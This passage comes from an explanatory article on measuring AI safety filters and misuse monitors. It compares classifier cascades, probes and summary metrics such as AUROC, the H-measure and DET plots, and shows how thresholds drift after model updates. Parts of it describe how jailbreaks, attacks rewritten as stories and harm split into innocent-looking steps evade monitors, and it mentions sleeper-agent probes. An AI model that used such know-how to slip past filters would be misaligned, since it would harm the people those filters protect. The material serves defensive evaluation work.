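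Larger bounties and better guidance should raise the failure rate by helping testers find failures, while free attempts should lower it by encouraging speculative attempts that add to the denominator. To exclude people who were using the free access for something else, the researchers only counted attempts by people who had more than 5% of their queries refused. A filter that refuses more readily will bring more people over that limit, which adds to the denominator and could make its failure rate look lower.

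As with search times, the testers' skill matters. Experts outside the bounty programme, using automated tools and considerable effort, found methods that worked against the two-stage cascade across the questions. The five failures in the table apparently don't include these methods.

I would treat the failure rates of the two systems on the frontier as tied. The two-stage cascade then refuses 140 fewer queries per million, while the production system needs an eighth of the compute. Cunningham and colleagues say the production system has the best trade-off. That is reasonable if compute is expensive, but the choice also depends on how much those 140 refusals matter.

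### Sixteen classifiers and nine error rates

A single refusal rate doesn't show which users a filter refuses. Cunningham and colleagues set a probe and separate classifiers to the same refusal rate, 0.1% of WildChat conversations, and the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the classifiers did.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports error rates separately for different kinds of prompt. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested 13 probes and three language models on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They used five sets of attacks: short prompts, long prompts, conversations with several turns, known jailbreaks, and attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. They also used four sets of benign prompts. Two sets contained ordinary prompts, which were short in one set and padded with computer code in the other to an average of more than 900,000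 tokens (words or pieces of words). The other two contained hard prompts, legitimate security questions that look like attacks.

Dominance is almost no help with nine error rates, because fifteen of the sixteen classifiers are on the frontier. The other is a linear probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt. An attention probe, which learns which parts of a prompt to weight more heavily, beats it on all nine sets.

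The researchers therefore combined the nine rates into a weighted error:

$$E = \frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here *e* is the error rate on one set and *w* is its weight. The weight is 5 for a miss rate, 2 for a false alarm rate on hard cases and 50 for a false alarm rate on ordinary prompts. The researchers wanted a filter that almost never flags ordinary prompts, but they could accept occasional false alarms on hard cases.

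These weights imply how many false alarms a miss counts as. The five attack sets have a total weight of 25, and the two ordinary sets have 100. Leaving out the hard cases, the weighting matches the expected cost formula from the previous section with π*C*/(1 − π) = 0.25. A miss then counts as about 250 false alarms at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, and about 2,500 at 1 in 10,000.

The table shows five of the classifiers. The rolling attention probes average over short stretches of the prompt and keep the highest average.

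| Classifier | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Misses, long attacks | Misses, rewritten attacks | Weighted error | Rank of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.04% | 1 |
| Rolling attention probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.64% | 6 |
| Rolling attention probe, 20 heads | 1.0% | 5.2% | 50.6% | 2.74% | 7 |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% | 9 |
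| MultiMax (Attn Trained) | 44.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 21.93% | 15 |

MultiMax (Attn Trained) has the lowest miss rate, or ties for it, on four of the five attack sets and is within a quarter of a percentage point of the lowest on the fifth. But it flags 357 of the 812 long ordinary prompts, and errors on that set account for nearly 90% of its weighted error. Someone who compared only catch rates would probably choose it without seeing this problem.

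The probe uses the highest scores anywhere in the prompt, so a short harmful passage in a long prompt isn't averaged away. But every additional token adds another chance of a false alarm. If each token independently had a 1 in 1.55 million chance of setting off the filter, a prompt of 900,000 tokens would set it off 44% of the time. The researchers chose the thresholds on short prompts, so they couldn't account for this.

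### Changing the weights

The ranking changes considerably in an appendix that weights misses 1 instead of 5 and uses new thresholds chosen to match. Gemini 2.5 Flash falls from first of sixteen to eighth of fifteen (the appendix omits one probe), and the rolling attention probe with 20 heads rises from seventh to first. The attention probe comes third even though it now misses 92% of long attacks.

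MultiMax (Attn Trained) rises only from fifteenth to twelfth, but its false alarms on long ordinary prompts drop from 44% to 3.8% and its misses on rewritten attacks rise from 3.9% to 41.5%. Part of the change may come from choosing a different training run, but much of this probe's poor result seems to have been due to its threshold.

The researchers first used a weight of 1, then switched to 5 because the miss rates were extremely high. That is a sensible reason, and they disclose it, but it means they chose the final weights after seeing some results.

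The published totals also don't match the stated weights. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the stated weights give a weighted error of 3.14%, but the published figure is 2.04%, which results from a weight of 2 on each attack set. With the stated weights, Flash is still first and MultiMax (Attn Trained) is still fifteenth, but Gemini 2.5 Pro drops from second to fourth.

Giving long and short ordinary prompts equal weight is also questionable, since prompts of 900,000 tokens are presumably rare. If they make up 1% of ordinary traffic, the combined weight of 100 should be split into 1 for long prompts and 99 for short ones. With this split, the other stated weights and the same thresholds, MultiMax (Attn Trained) rises from fifteenth to seventh. A version of the 20-head rolling attention probe that was eleventh in the published ranking comes first. It flags 6.5% of long ordinary prompts, which matters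 much less if such prompts are rare.

Instead of weighting the measures, you can limit some and optimise another. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) do this for monitors that watch AI agents in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. They limit the false alarm rate to 10% and look for the monitor that most often raises its first flag after the agent first commits to something harmful and no later than when it carries out the harmful goal. A later flag may not prevent the harm, since stolen data, for example, can't be recalled.

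Timing made a large difference to monitors' results on harmful tasks split into innocent-looking steps. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUROC of 0.95, but all 17 monitor set-ups were poor at locating the harm. Setting a limit on false alarms is easier to explain than weighting each measure, but it ignores differences between monitors that meet the limit. For example, monitors with 9% and 1% false alarms count as equally good if both are within the limit and flag the same number of attacks on time.

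### Cascades and their frontiers

The cost of running a cascade depends on how much traffic reaches its second stage. In the Gemini study, a probe scores every prompt, and two thresholds divide the scores into three ranges. The system allows prompts in the lowest range, flags those in the highest and sends the rest to a language model.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, the best cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost. The cascade sent 8% of prompts to Flash according to the main results, but about 3% according to an appendix.

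A cascade can make fewer errors than the language model inside it because the probe and the language model make different mistakes. The method in the appendix on finding the best thresholds starts by sending every prompt to the language model. It then moves prompts to the probe from both ends of the score range, beginning with whichever group adds the fewest errors per language model call avoided. Here is an invented example with 1,000 prompts, counting all errors equally.

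| Change | Language model calls | Total errors | Added errors per call saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything to the language model | 1,000 | 30 | |
| Probe flags the 20 highest scores | 980 | 27 | −0.15 |
| Probe also passes the 700 lowest | 280 | 23 | −0.006 |
| Probe also passes the next 200 | 80 | 29 | 0.03 |
| Probe also flags the next 30 | 50 | 35 | 0.20 |

The first two changes reduce both calls and errors, so only the last three rows are on the frontier. The fewest errors is 23, which takes 280 calls. An operator with a tighter budget could use 80 calls and still make one fewer error than the language model alone.

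You can order the changes separately at each end of the score range, because passing low-scoring prompts doesn't affect what happens to high-scoring ones. If a group of prompts would add errors at first and remove them later, the method treats the group as one step and uses its average. This is the convex hull construction applied to cost and errors.

If the budget falls between two rows, an operator can mix settings at random, just as they can mix two filters. Using the 280-call and 80-call settings half the time each takes 180 calls and makes 26 errors on average. The appendix shows that no mix of thresholds can do better than this, and that reaching the point with the fewest errors never requires randomisation, as with the best corner of the hull.

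On the study's graph of cost against weighted error, Flash appears to be a better second stage than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost. However, the researchers urge caution about this ranking because most operating points have overlapping confidence intervals. They also swept the thresholds on the test data, so some points may be on the frontier partly by luck. They considered this acceptable because they were varying only one parameter.

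The error bars also measure different kinds of uncertainty. To build each probe, the researchers trained 100 copies from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. A probe's error bar shows how much the result would vary if they repeated this process. A language model's bar shows only the uncertainty from using a limited number of test prompts, and a cascade's bar combines the two. You therefore can't tell whether a probe or a language model is reliably better by comparing their error bars. A paired comparison on the same prompts would be more informative, ideally with the probe's training repeated.

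To compare probes with each other, the researchers resampled the training runs. The rolling attention probe in the sixth row of the ranking beat the two linear probes in every resample. It beat a probe designed by AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's automated program search, in only 51% of them. The researchers chose the rolling probe for their later experiments over one with a slightly lower weighted error (2.50% against 2.64%) because the other probe's results were much more uncertain.

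### Hypervolume

Comparing two cascades means comparing their whole frontiers, because one may be better at low cost and the other at high cost. Researchers who study optimisation with several goals often summarise a frontier by its hypervolume. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (2020) defines this as the size of the region that a set of points dominates, up to a chosen reference point. This size is an area for two measures and a volume for three.

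Anthropic's two frontier systems are a simple example. The two-stage cascade had 8.78 failures per million attempts and 36 refusals per 100,000 queries, and the production system had 5.05 and 50. The reference point here is 20 failures and 80 refusals, in the same units.

- Two-stage cascade: (20 − 8.78) × (80 − 36) = 494
- Production system: (20 − 5.05) × (80 − 50) = 449
- Both together: 494 + 449 − 337 = 606, where 337 is the area that both dominate

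Hypervolume is useful because a set of points that dominates another always has the higher hypervolume, as *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013) explains. But a higher hypervolume doesn't imply dominance. For example, the two-stage cascade has a hypervolume of 494 and the other system has 449, even though neither dominates the other.

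The choice of reference point can also change which system scores higher. With the reference point at 150 refusals instead of 80, the production system scores 1,495 and the two-stage cascade 1,279. The order reverses at about 92 refusals. *Expected Hypervolume Maximization for Multiobjective Optimization under Uncertainties* (2026) says the reference point should be worse than every point on the true frontier, but both 80 and 150 meet that condition here.

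*On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) gives a more specific rule, which is to go beyond the frontier's worst value on each measure by a tenth of that measure's range. For Anthropic's systems, this gives 9.15 failures and 51.4 refusals, and both systems score 5.74. This rule always gives equal scores to the two points of a two-point frontier, so we can't learn anything about the filters from the tie.

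The scale of each measure can also affect the comparison. Changing the units of refusals from a percentage to a number per million multiplies every hypervolume by the same amount, so it can't change the order. Taking logarithms can change both the order and the relative size of the gaps. Suppose you add compute as a third measure, with a reference value of 150, and keep the original reference values of 20 for failures and 80 for refusals. The production system's hypervolume is then 9% higher than the two-stage cascade's, but about twice as high if compute is measured on a logarithmic scale.

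A single hypervolume also does not show sampling error. At the top of its confidence interval, the production system would have 28 failures per million attempts. That is above the original reference point of 20, so the system's hypervolume would be zero.

Hypervolume is most useful for comparing whole frontiers, such as those of two cascades, over the range of costs and errors an operator would accept. If moving the reference point within that range changes which frontier has the larger hypervolume, the frontiers themselves are more informative than the hypervolumes.

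AUROC is a hypervolume, the area that an ROC curve dominates when the reference point is a catch rate of 0% and a false alarm rate of 100%. Because that point is far from any useful setting, AUROC includes many thresholds that no operator would choose.

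## Which summary numbers still separate filters near the ceiling?

If you join the tabled points of filters A and B with straight lines, A's AUROC is 0.9978 and B's is 0.9969. By AUROC, A is therefore slightly better, although B raises only a quarter as many false alarms as A at a catch rate of 99.9%.

The two AUROCs are so close because most of AUROC's average comes from false alarm rates that hardly any operator would accept. False alarm rates above 12% make up 88% of the horizontal axis. In that range, both filters catch at least 99.9% of harmful messages, and the areas under their curves differ by only 0.00004.

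Writing AUROC as an average helps explain why A comes out ahead. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that AUROC equals one minus the average false alarm rate when the threshold is set at the score of each harmful message in turn. The table splits this average for the 1,000 harmful messages.

| Harmful messages | Contribution to 1 − AUROC, A | Contribution to 1 − AUROC, B |
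|---|---|---|
| 900 highest-scoring | 0.00045 | 0.00180 |
| Next 90 | 0.00056 | 0.00057 |
| 10 lowest-scoring | 0.00119 | 0.00070 |
| Total | 0.00220 | 0.00307 |

Every harmful message has the same weight, so A's small advantage on 900 easy messages outweighs B's large advantage on the ten hardest. But an operator who needs a 99% catch rate will never set the threshold as high as those 900 messages' scores.

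A's lead is also fragile because the largest number in the table, 0.00180, comes from a straight line drawn below B's first tabled point. If testers found that B catches 80% of harmful messages at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, B's AUROC would rise to 0.9981.

### Areas over part of the curve

A partial area leaves out the thresholds that don't matter. The oldest version, which McClish proposed in 1989, covers a range of false alarm rates from *F*₁ to *F*₂. Dividing the area by the width of the range gives the average catch rate over it. On this scale a filter that scores at random gets very little credit over a low range (0.005 between 0% and 1%), so McClish also rescaled the area *P*:

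$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{P-P_{\min}}{P_{\max}-P_{\min}}\right) \qquad P_{\min}=\frac{F_2^2-F_1^2}{2} \qquad P_{\max}=F_2-F_1$$

*P*min is the area under the diagonal, so random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, as with AUROC. Over the 0% to 1% range, A's average catch rate of 0.90 becomes 0.95 and B's 0.75 becomes 0.88. The rescaling makes different ranges easier to compare, but it can't change which filter scores higher within one range.

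A second kind of partial area covers a range of catch rates, and Jiang, Metz and Nishikawa introduced it in 1996 for highly sensitive medical tests. For catch rates above *R*₀, the normalised area is

$$\frac{1}{1-R_0}\int_{R_0}^{1}\bigl(1-F(R)\bigr)\,dR$$

where *F*(*R*) is the false alarm rate at catch rate *R*. This is one minus the average false alarm rate over that range. Above 99%, the average is 11.9% for A and 7.0% for B, so the areas are 0.88 and 0.93, and B is now ahead.

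A third kind of summary number limits both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. It measures how much of a box in the upper left corner of the ROC plot lies under the curve. The table compares several choices, each as a share of the largest possible area.

| Part of the ROC plot | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it (AUROC) | 0.998 | 0.997 | A |
| False alarm rates from 0% to 1% | 0.90 | 0.75 | A |
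| False alarm rates from 1% to 10% | 0.992 | 0.998 | B |
| Catch rates above 99% | 0.88 | 0.93 | B |
| Catch rates above 90%, false alarm rates below 1% | 0.46 | 0.33 | A |
| Catch rates above 99%, false alarm rates below 5% | 0.08 | 0.54 | B |

The last row separates the filters most clearly, because A's curve only enters that box at a false alarm rate of 2%. But someone who wanted A to win could choose the row above it, so testers should fix the limits before they see the curves. Any range of false alarm rates that starts at zero favours A, however far it extends, because A gains more at low rates than it loses at higher ones.

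Partial areas for high catch rates also depend on very little data. With 1,000 harmful examples, the area above 99% depends on the ten with the lowest scores. If one of B's ten is a mislabeled harmless message that scores in the middle of the benign messages, its false alarm rate is 50%. That contributes five percentage points to the average of ten, which is the whole gap between A and B. The last stretch, from 99.9% to 100%, is another straight line that is not based on data. The ranking doesn't depend on that stretch, since the areas without it are 0.93 for A and 0.98 for B.

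### The argument from privacy attacks

The best-known case against AUROC in this kind of work comes from research on membership inference, where an attacker tries to tell whether a record was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compares two imaginary attacks. The first identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. The second is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Both have the same average accuracy. Only the first really violates anyone's privacy, yet its AUROC is barely above 50%.

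A real attack showed the reverse problem. It guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's error on that record is low, and it was right 60% of the time on a balanced test. But among the 1% of records it rated most likely to be in the training data, it was right only 48% of the time, and it did no better than chance at any false alarm rate below 20%. Its accuracy came from the records it rated unlikely to be in the training data, and it was right about all of the 1% it rated least likely.

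Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend plotting ROC curves with both axes on logarithmic scales and summarizing them by the catch rate at a very low false alarm rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. Later work has largely followed them. *LeakBoost* (2026), which presents a new membership inference attack, reports catch rates at low false alarm rates. It also reports the partial area under the curve over the same region, on the grounds that an area is more stable than a single point, and gives the full AUROC only for comparison with older studies.

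The same problem arises with probes for misaligned AI models. Anthropic published probes for detecting sleeper agents (models trained to misbehave when they see a trigger), and their AUROCs were all between about 97% and 99%. The graphs enlarged the region below a 5% false alarm rate, so readers could estimate catch rates at 1% but not at 0.1%. If someone later built a probe with the same catch rate and a tenth of the false alarms, they would have had no published figure to compare it with. A researcher with a background in differential privacy proposed that alignment work adopt both of Carlini and colleagues' recommendations, and a log-log version of the main graph followed.

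Only half of this advice applies to a filter that must catch nearly everything. A privacy attacker can miss most records but needs to be right about the few they name, whereas an operator guarding against catastrophic misuse can often tolerate false alarms but not misses. A logarithmic catch-rate axis helps the attacker but not the operator, because it stretches the low catch rates and squeezes the high ones. If the axis runs from 0.1% to 100% on a graph 10 cm tall, catch rates from 90% to 99.9% take up 1.5 mm. They take up 10 mm on an ordinary axis and 67 mm on a logarithmic axis for the miss rate.

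### Area on a logarithmic scale

The logarithmic false alarm axis can also produce a single number. The log-scale area is

$$\frac{1}{\ln(F_2/F_1)}\int_{F_1}^{F_2}\frac{R(F)}{F}\,dF$$

where *R*(*F*) is the catch rate at false alarm rate *F*. It is still an average catch rate, but each tenfold range of false alarm rates has equal weight. The lower limit can't be zero, since a logarithmic axis never reaches zero. Between 0.1% and 10%, half the weight falls below 1%, compared with 9% on an ordinary axis.

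Over that range, the log-scale area is 0.96 for A and 0.83 for B, while the ordinary areas are 0.988 and 0.982. The logarithmic scale makes A's lead more than twenty times as wide, but nearly all of that lead comes from false alarm rates between 0.1% and 0.4%. If the range starts at 1% instead, B is ahead, 0.996 to 0.988.

The concentrated ROC curve stretches the same end of the axis more gently. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) uses a version in which false alarm rates up to 50% take up 97% of the axis, but those below 1% take up only 7%.

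Researchers have begun to use log-scale area for safety filters. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, calculate it over false alarm rates from 0.1% to 10% for probes that detect requests about chemical and biological weapons. They say that AUROC gives too much weight to high false alarm rates and that the catch rate at a single false alarm rate is too noisy. Their probe flags a conversation only when several passages look harmful.

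On the biological test sets, with Meta's Llama 3.1 as the protected model, this probe had an AUROC of 98.2%, compared with 95.8% for a rolling attention probe like those in the Gemini study. Their log-scale areas were 82% and about 56%. Most of that difference came from one of the two test sets, which contained conversations about biology. The rolling probe's log-scale area was only 20% on that set and 93% on the other, where the benign examples were ordinary chats. This weakness would matter to an operator whose users include many biologists, but it is hard to see from the AUROCs.

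The two measures can also rank filters differently. On six sets of other high-stakes conversations, He and colleagues report that their probe had the highest AUROC. But its average log-scale area across the six sets with Llama 3.1 was 66.5%, lower than the averages for three probes that read the whole conversation before scoring it (67.1% to 69.7%).

A log-scale area needs many benign examples. One of the chemistry test sets has only 50, so a single false alarm gives a rate of 2%. The range from 0.1% to 2% makes up 65% of the log-scale area, and the result there depends on the one or two benign examples with the highest scores. Testers need at least 1,000 benign examples to measure a false alarm rate of 0.1% at all, and many more to measure it well.

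Log-scale area is therefore a good summary for a filter that blocks users and must raise few false alarms. For a first stage that has to catch nearly everything, it is better to put the miss rate on a log scale. This gives catch rates from 90% to 99% the same weight as those from 99% to 99.9%. Averaged this way over both ranges, the false alarm rate is 4.9% for A and 1.6% for B. With equal weight for each percentage point of catch rate, the averages are 1.2% and 0.8%, so the log scale doubles the ratio between the filters.

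### Detection error tradeoff plots

A detection error tradeoff (DET) plot shows the miss rate against the false alarm rate on stretched axes, so the best corner is the lower left. It places each rate *p* at Φ⁻¹(*p*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On this scale 50% is at 0, 10% at −1.28, 1% at −2.33 and 0.1% at −3.09, so the distance from 10% to 1% is almost as large as the distance from 50% to 10%.

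The tutorial *Detection error tradeoff (DET) curve*, from the software library scikit-learn, plots the same two classifiers as ROC curves and as DET curves. The ROC curves look alike except in the upper left corner, while the DET curves are distinguishable over most of the graph.

For filters A and B, suppose both plots are 10 cm wide, with the DET axes running from 0.1% to 50%.

| Catch rate | Gap between A and B on the ROC plot | Gap on the DET plot |
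|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.3 mm, A ahead | 8 mm, A ahead |
| 99.9% | 9 mm, B ahead | 23 mm, B ahead |

On the ROC plot, a reader could easily overlook that A is ever ahead. On the DET plot the crossing is obvious.

The slope of a DET curve is also useful. If a filter's scores are normally distributed for both harmful and benign messages, the curve is a straight line, and it is steeper when the harmful scores are bunched more tightly than the benign ones. A's four points lie almost on a line with a slope of −1. B's points fall more than twice as steeply, so raising B's catch rate adds fewer false alarms than raising A's.

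A DET plot contains the same information as an ROC plot but enlarges the region with the least data. The lowest points for A and B are each based on a single miss. Testers should draw confidence intervals on the plot, or readers will mistake a 23 mm gap for a firm result.

### Precision-recall area

A precision-recall curve plots precision against catch rate, and the area under it is the average precision over all catch rates. Many researchers prefer this area to AUROC when harmful examples are rare.

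Saito and Rehmsmeier support the precision-recall curve with a simulation of two classifiers that had the same AUROC, 0.8, but differed in how well they ranked positive examples near the very top. The classifier that did worse there caught half of the positives at a false alarm rate of 16%. Its precision at that point was about 75% with equal numbers of positives and negatives, but only about 25% with ten times as many negatives. Its ROC curve was the same for both class balances, while the precision-recall curve showed the drop in precision and also separated the two classifiers.

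They also retested programs that search for microRNA genes, using 819 real genes and 11,060 decoys. Two programs were near the ceiling on AUROC, with 0.992 for MiRFinder and 0.991 for miPred. Their precision-recall areas were 0.945 and 0.976, which put miPred ahead by 0.031 instead of behind by 0.001. On a second test set, with 111 genes among more than 13,000 candidates, the program with the best AUROC (0.886) had a precision-recall area of 0.054, half that of MiRFinder.

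Precision-recall area can separate classifiers near the ceiling, but McDermott and colleagues object that it rewards the wrong improvements for some tasks. The nine messages from the first section illustrate their argument. From highest score to lowest, with H for harmful and b for benign, they are H H b H b H b b b. Two harmful messages each rank just below a benign one, and swapping either pair corrects a mistake.

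| Change | AUROC | Precision-recall area | False alarm rate at a 100% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.854 | 40% |
| Swap the higher pair | 0.90 | 0.917 | 40% |
| Swap the lower pair | 0.90 | 0.888 | 20% |

AUROC rises equally for both corrections. Precision-recall area, computed here as the average of the precision at each harmful message, rises almost twice as much from correcting the higher pair. But only the lower pair matters to an operator who has to catch every harmful message. McDermott and colleagues prove that the two measures differ this way in general, and they recommend AUROC over precision-recall area when misses do serious harm.

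The same preference can neglect rare kinds of misuse. In their simulations with two groups, one with 5% positive examples and the other with 1%, choosing changes by precision-recall area mainly improved results for the 5% group. In one set-up, results for the 1% group got worse. Results on real data were mixed where the groups had similar base rates.

They also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 claiming that precision-recall area is better for rare classes. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim.

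The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Saito and Rehmsmeier mostly care whether readers can tell how a classifier will perform, which precision does show if the test set has the right base rate. McDermott and colleagues are concerned with choosing between classifiers, where only their order matters. Carlini and colleagues avoid precision because the base rate is often unknown.

Precision-recall area is much higher for filter A than for filter B, even though B is better at high catch rates. It is 0.87 for A and 0.68 for B on the test set, and 0.45 and 0.18 at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. The hardest 1% of harmful messages can add at most 0.01 to the area, so B's advantage on them barely changes the total. AUROC is the better of the two measures for comparing filters at high catch rates, as McDermott and colleagues say, but it is also higher for A. A partial area restricted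 to high catch rates is more suitable than either.

### The H-measure

Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, raises a more fundamental objection, that AUROC is inconsistent even as an average. Suppose the operator always uses the threshold with the lowest expected cost, given the relative cost of misses and false alarms. AUROC then amounts to an average of that lowest expected cost over all possible relative costs, but the weight on each relative cost depends on the filter's own scores. Comparing two filters for the same job by AUROC therefore applies a different assumption to each about how bad a miss is. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, liken this to letting the object being measured determine the choice of instrument.

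Hand's alternative, the H-measure, uses the same weights for every filter. Let *c* be the cost of a false alarm and 1 − *c* the cost of a miss, so that a miss is worth *C* = (1 − *c*)/*c* false alarms. Then

$$L=\int_0^1 \min_t\bigl[c(1-\pi)F_t+(1-c)\pi(1-R_t)\bigr]\,w(c)\,dc \qquad H=1-\frac{L}{L_{\max}}$$

where *t* is the threshold, *w*(*c*) is the weight on each relative cost and *L*max is the cost with a useless filter. A perfect filter scores 1 and a useless one 0. Since only the best threshold at each cost counts, the calculation uses the convex hull of the ROC curve, which, as *Maintaining AUC and H-measure over time* (2021) points out, makes a filter look somewhat better than it is.

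Hand and Anagnostopoulos accept that there is no objective way to choose *w*(*c*). They advise reporting H twice, once with weights that reflect the researcher's own view of the costs and once with a standard set. Hand's first standard, a Beta(2, 2) distribution, treated the two errors symmetrically. That made little sense for problems such as card fraud, where fraudulent cases are very rare and missing one costs far more than phoning an honest customer.

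The 2012 paper considers two replacement distributions. Both peak where *c* equals the base rate, so if the base rate is 1 in 1,000, a miss counts as much as 999 false alarms at the peak. The paper rejects one of them because swapping the two class labels would change its results. The two distributions rank A and B in opposite orders.

| Distribution of *c* | Weight where a miss is worth over 175 false alarms | H for A | H for B |
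|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1.001, 1.999), recommended | about 1% | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Beta(2, 1000), rejected | about 98% | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The recommended distribution is so broad that its peak hardly matters. Half of its weight falls where a miss is worth less than about 2.4 false alarms, which seems too low when the miss is a request for help with a weapon. The default is therefore a poor choice when using the H-measure for a safety filter. Hand and Anagnostopoulos give a formula that centres the distribution on the operator's own estimate of how many false alarms a miss is worth, and narrows it as the operator becomes more certain.

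Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri reply to Hand in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* that AUROC does have a consistent meaning. Hand assumes that operators always choose the threshold with the lowest expected cost, but they might instead choose what share of traffic to flag. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) shows that if every flag rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, AUROC translates directly into an expected cost, with the same assumption for every filter. *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) calls the cost assumptions of the H-measure, the proposed replacement for AUROC, arbitrary.

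This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't make AUROC useful near the ceiling. The flag rates of Anthropic's two-stage systems ranged from 0.05% to about 10%, and an average over all flag rates puts most of its weight on rates that no such service would use. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) makes a similar criticism in medical statistics, describing averaging the catch rate evenly over all false alarm rates as clinically irrelevant.

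The H-measure at least makes its assumptions explicit, and an operator who knows roughly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm can use that to set *w*(*c*). Often the operator doesn't need to specify *w*(*c*) at all. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, for example, knowing that a miss is worse than 175 false alarms is enough to choose B.

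## Does an operating point chosen in testing hold in use?

The comparisons so far assume that a threshold gives the same catch rate and false alarm rate in use as it did in testing. But the threshold usually stays fixed after testing, while the messages, their senders and sometimes the model behind the filter change. If two filters' error rates change by different amounts, the one that performed better at a matched catch rate in testing may no longer be better.

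### How a fixed threshold goes wrong

The scores can all move up or down together, the filter can get worse at separating harmful from benign messages, or the mix of messages can change.

The nine messages from the first section show what happens when all the scores move together. The threshold stays at 0.70.

| Change to every score | Catch rate | False alarm rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 20% | 0.85 |
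| Add 0.35 | 100% | 40% | 0.85 |
| Subtract 0.10 | 50% | 0% | 0.85 |

If every score shifts by the same amount, AUROC stays the same because each harmful message still scores higher than the same benign ones. Moving the threshold by that amount restores the catch rate and the false positive rate exactly.

Choosing a new threshold helps less with the other two changes. Suppose a filter's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for benign messages and 4 for harmful ones. A threshold of 1.67 catches 99% of harmful messages.

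| Change after testing | Catch rate | False alarm rate | AUROC | False alarm rate after resetting the catch rate to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 4.7% | 0.998 | 4.7% |
| All scores fall by 0.5 | 96.6% | 1.5% | 0.998 | 4.7% |
| Only harmful scores fall by 0.5 | 96.6% | 4.7% | 0.993 | 12% |
| A tenth of harmful messages use a disguise that lowers their scores by 2 | 95.4% | 4.7% | 0.990 | 24% |

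In the last two rows, a new threshold can restore the catch rate or keep the false alarm rate, but not both. To get both back, developers have to improve the filter. AUROC is still at least 0.99 in every row, although the false alarm rate at a 99% catch rate ranges from 4.7% to 24%. (A change in the base rate alone moves neither error rate, though it changes precision and can change which threshold costs least.)

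### A probe left in place after a model update

An operating point is especially likely to shift when the filter reads a model's internal activations, because updating the model changes the filter's input even if the messages stay the same. Shire and Kim (2026) measured this effect in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained linear probes on 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. Then they replaced the model with an updated version, kept the probes and thresholds, and reran the same test prompts.

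They did this for 16 updates to public models of up to 9 billion parameters. The seven updates in the first phase started from base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. Most of the nine in the second phase started from models that already follow instructions. They also used a second set of prompts for two of the updates, which makes 18 cases.

The false alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the nine first-phase cases and in two of the nine second-phase cases. It fell by more than half in one other case. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

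| Update | False alarm rate | Catch rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to instruct | 1.01% to 15.12% | 39.6% to 79.1% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | about 1% to about 3% | 42.0% to 57.0% | 0.916 to 0.916 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | about 1% to under 0.1% | 73.8% to 36.5% | 0.978 to 0.973 |

The update in the last row is the most worrying for safety, because the probe's catch rate fell by half while users saw fewer refusals. It is the only such case in the study, so it is little evidence of how often this happens. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two phases, so the kind of update may not explain the higher failure rate in the first phase. Before the updates, these probes caught only 37% to 83% of harmful prompts, well below the ceiling.

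Most of the damage was repairable. Shire and Kim predicted each new false alarm rate from just the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores after the update. In the second phase, the prediction was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual rate for 90% of 63 combinations of update and model layer, compared with 73% when they used the mean alone. So the scores had mostly shifted and stretched, which largely preserves their order. Training a new probe on the updated model barely improved AUROC.

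The researchers tried several repairs that need no new labels. The table gives the resulting false alarm rate in the nine first-phase cases, as a multiple of the 1% target.

| Repair | False alarm rate ÷ target |
|---|---|
| Set a new threshold on 1,000 stored benign prompts, scored through the new model | 0.98 to 1.02 |
| Keep the threshold at the same rank among live traffic | 0.98 to 1.09 |
| The same, if harmful traffic rises from 1% to 5% | 0.12 to 0.31 |
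| Rescale the probe's inputs to fit live traffic | 4.7 to 24 |
| Map the new activations back onto the old ones by ridge regression | off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine |

Rescaling on live traffic fails because half the prompts used for the original scaling were harmful, while nearly all live traffic is benign. Rescaling therefore moves benign prompts to where the midpoint between the classes used to be, so many more of them cross the threshold.

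Resetting the threshold on the stored benign prompts works well but restores only the false alarm rate. For the Mistral base model, the catch rate was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% after the reset. An operator who needs a fixed catch rate also has to store harmful prompts and set the threshold on those.

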